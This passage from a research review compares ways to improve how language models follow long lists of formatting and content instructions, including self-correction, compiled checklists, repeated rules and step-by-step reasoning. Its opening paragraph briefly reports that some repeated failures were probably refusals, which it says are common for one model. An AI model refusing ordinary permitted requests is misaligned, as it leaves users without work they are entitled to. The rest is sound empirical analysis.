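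Some of these repeated failures were probably refusals, which are common for GPT-5.2, one of the models tested. But Llama 4 Maverick, which almost never refuses, had about as large a shortfall. Most failures therefore aren't random slips. This is consistent with all three accounts, since the same request can overload a model, draw its attention away from a rule or be unfamiliar to it on every attempt.

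### Finding the broken rule

Best-of-five scoring assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. Elder and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to do the checking. Llama-3.3-70B wrote a draft, then five rewrites meant to fix the instructions it had broken, and then chose the best rewrite itself. With ten instructions, the share followed rose from 66% in the draft to 70%. When a program chose the rewrite instead, the share reached about 75%, a gain of 8.5 points over the draft.

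The judge was right about 73% of the time, which is low because a judge that passed every instruction in the ten-instruction drafts would have been right 66% of the time. Poor checking therefore wasted about half of the possible gain. It can't explain the remaining failures, since even the best of five rewrites broke a quarter of the instructions.

Five rewrites of a draft also worked better than five fresh answers, which suggests that repairing a text is easier for a model than getting everything right at once. Telling the model why each instruction had failed slightly reduced the gain. The attention account predicts that specific explanations would help, but the judge was so unreliable that some of the explanations must have been wrong.

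Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, went further in splitting up the task:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A model breaks the request into a list of separate constraints.
3. A critic checks the answer against the list and names any constraints it broke.
4. The first model revises the answer, and the last two steps repeat until the critic is satisfied or the process reaches a set limit.

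They tried this with Mistral 7B, a small model, on IFEval and on 302 requests that real users had sent to AI assistants.

| Help given to Mistral | Gain on real requests | Gain on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own list of constraints and weak feedback | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| A perfect list and weak feedback | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Strong feedback | 22.0% | 33.8% |

With strong feedback, Mistral outperformed GPT-4 on both tests. It could evidently write many of the answers it had at first got wrong, so not all its failures came from a limit on how many constraints it could satisfy in one text. But the method changes two things at once, because the feedback draws attention to the broken rules and the repeated revisions let the model deal with a few problems at a time, as people do when they segment a task.

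A strategy that Elder and colleagues call Map Reduce comes closer to pure segmentation. The model rewrites the draft separately for each broken instruction, then merges the rewrites into one answer. This improved on the original draft but did worse than choosing among five complete rewrites, and it needed much more computation. Interacting rules would cause trouble during merging, because adding a sentence from one rewrite may break the word count that another rewrite got right.

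### Compiling a long list into a better prompt

Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the instructions rather than the answers. It grouped the instructions by type, merged any that overlapped and noted which should take priority wherever two conflicted. The result was a numbered checklist that ended with an instruction to verify every item. A developer needs to do this only once for each set of instructions.

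With 8 to 20 instructions, the compiled prompt raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3. Sonnet itself lost 1.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Across nine models from three companies, those that followed fewer instructions at the start generally gained more from the rewrite, and the largest model from each company gained little or nothing. (Part of that pattern is automatic, because a model that scores low by bad luck will tend to improve on a second test.)

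The controls show that neither extra text nor reordering alone explains why compiling the list helped GPT-5-mini. With 20 instructions, the model followed 20% of the original list, 21% when the researchers padded the list with extra text, 21% when they only reordered it, and 32% when they compiled it. Sonnet did worse with all three altered versions than with the original, and padding and reordering hurt it more than compiling did.

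Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model works out the structure of a messy list while reading it, whereas a weak model needs it stated explicitly. This would fit either the attention account or the training-distribution account, since a tidy checklist may be both easier to use and more familiar. But the notes on conflicts could also produce the gain. For example, a note telling the model to give up JSON could let it follow several rules that conflict with JSON, without making any of them easier to notice. Neither control included such notes, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the checklist's structure.

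### Repeating the instructions

Repeating the instructions tests access more directly, because it changes where the model finds the rules but not the rules themselves. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), models answered questions about images in conversations with as many as six user instructions spread across the turns. *Instruction Capacity* describes these as simple requirements on form, such as a sentence's length or first letter, which stayed in force until the end of the conversation of up to 20 turns. When the researchers added a copy of all the instructions at the end of the input, the per-constraint rate rose by an average of 22.3 points.

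| Model | Instructions only where the user gave them | Also repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |

The capacity account doesn't easily explain this result. If Sonnet had been unable to hold six instructions at once, a second copy would not have let it hold more. The attention account predicts the gain, if attention includes finding the relevant instructions in a long conversation. But on a stricter measure of whether models reliably followed every instruction, the average rose from 16% to only 43%, so finding the instructions wasn't the only problem.

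Newer models may have less trouble finding old instructions. Xu and colleagues found that in conversations of four to ten turns, models met constraints from the first turn as often as those stated just before the final answer. Repeating the constraints would probably help less in conversations of that length, though models still succeed less often in conversations of 50 turns.

A reminder can also refer to the rules without repeating them. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a writing request with one formatting rule, then added another task, such as a set of arithmetic problems. The models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers without the extra task and in 67% to 88% with it. A second version of the prompt put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance rose to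 90% to 100%.

The second version also left out the original writing request, so this result supports the attention account less strongly than it seems to. In the first version, a user might ask for an essay that ends with an exact phrase and then add an arithmetic problem. A model that ends the essay correctly and then solves the problem fails the check, because the phrase is no longer at the end of the response. Such rules suffered most. Adding one arithmetic problem cut DeepSeek-V3.1's success at ending with a required phrase by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words barely changed. Mittal attributes the difference to forgetting during a long answer, but some of it may come from uncertainty about which part of the answer the rule covers, which the second version removes by leaving out the essay.

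Mittal also compared otherwise identical prompts with and without the closing reminder, this time with one to five rules. With the reminder, the share of answers that met every rule rose by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each used only about ten prompts, so two or three answers could account for those extremes. A general reminder therefore seems to help little when there are several rules. *MMMT-IF* found a much larger effect, perhaps because it repeated the rules themselves, although its rules were also scattered through a conversation and Mittal's were not.

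### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning before the answer lets a model draft, count and check, so the capacity account predicts that it will help most with rules that need those steps. The reasoning also puts more text between the rules and the answer, which could make the rules harder to use.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all of them on ComplexBench, where some constraints depend on others. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. In the answers the researchers read, reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use a rare letter often enough. It hurt when models focused on content at the expense of a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

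The models' attention to the constraints was also lower when they answered after reasoning. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the reasoning itself takes a share of the attention. Using a trained classifier to choose when to reason raised Llama's score to 69.7%, still below its score without reasoning. Asking models to review their reasoning and answer improved results for most of them on IFEval's simple rules but worsened results for most of them on ComplexBench. Correcting one rule at a time is riskier when the rules depend on each other.

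Prompting an ordinary model to reason differs from using a model trained to reason. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their parameters. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points, left one Hunyuan model unchanged, and raised three others by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Although these average changes were small, between 10% and 20% of the Qwen3 answers went from passing to failing or the reverse.

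The effect depended on the kind of rule. For Qwen3, success rose by 5.3 points on rules that involve counting or coordinating the whole answer, and fell by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray comma is enough to fail. Much of that fall came from changes in answer length, since it was only about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which weakens that evidence, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same pattern.

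Writing about a rule didn't ensure that the model followed it. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely the reasoning dealt with each rule. For the counting and coordination rules, this score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02), and it was highest when the model passed without reasoning but failed with it. These failures resemble those of people who recite a rule and then ignore it. However, a model may also write more about the rules it finds hardest.

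Reasoning helped much more in the harder tests by Xu and colleagues, which used up to three constraints. It raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for the 27B version. GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Going from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning added only about 7 points. With reasoning, the Qwen models wrote between 5,300 and 6,100 tokens per answer instead of about 700.

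Both the models and the rules differ from those in the earlier studies, so it isn't clear which accounts for the larger gains. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra room for reasoning to plan around the constraints and check them. That would fit the capacity account, but reasoning can also restate a rule shortly before the model needs it, as a reminder would. An experimenter could test these explanations separately by giving models reasoning that only repeats the rules and comparing the results with those from reasoning that also includes drafting and counting.

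### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first (Vasileva) | No slower decline | None, and weak evidence against capacity |
| Higher output limit (Vasileva) | DeepSeek's half-success point moved from 3 rules to 5 | None, because the old limit cut answers short |
| Self-correction (Vasileva) | 0 to 11.5 points | Unclear, since the second pass also gave more room to write |
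| Five attempts (Vasileva) | 22 to 24 points, against 51 to 54 if attempts were independent | Any of the three, but not random slips |
| Rewriting a draft (Elder and colleagues) | 4 points, or 8.5 with a perfect checker | Unclear, since poor checking hides part of the gain |
| Separate checks and revision (Ferraz and colleagues) | 1.2% to 8.0% with weak feedback, 22.0% to 33.8% with strong | Attention, or capacity if the smaller steps matter |
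| Compiled prompt (Anand and Chattaraj) | 11.0 points for the weakest of three models, none for the strongest | Attention or training in weak models, unless conflict notes explain it |
| Repeating every rule (*MMMT-IF*) | 22.3 points | Attention |
| General reminder with up to five rules (Mittal) | 1.7 to 5.8 points | Attention, weakly |
| Longer reasoning (Li, Senthil Kumar, Xu and their colleagues) | From a loss of 16 points to a gain of 15 | Capacity for counting and coordination, attention where reasoning hurts |
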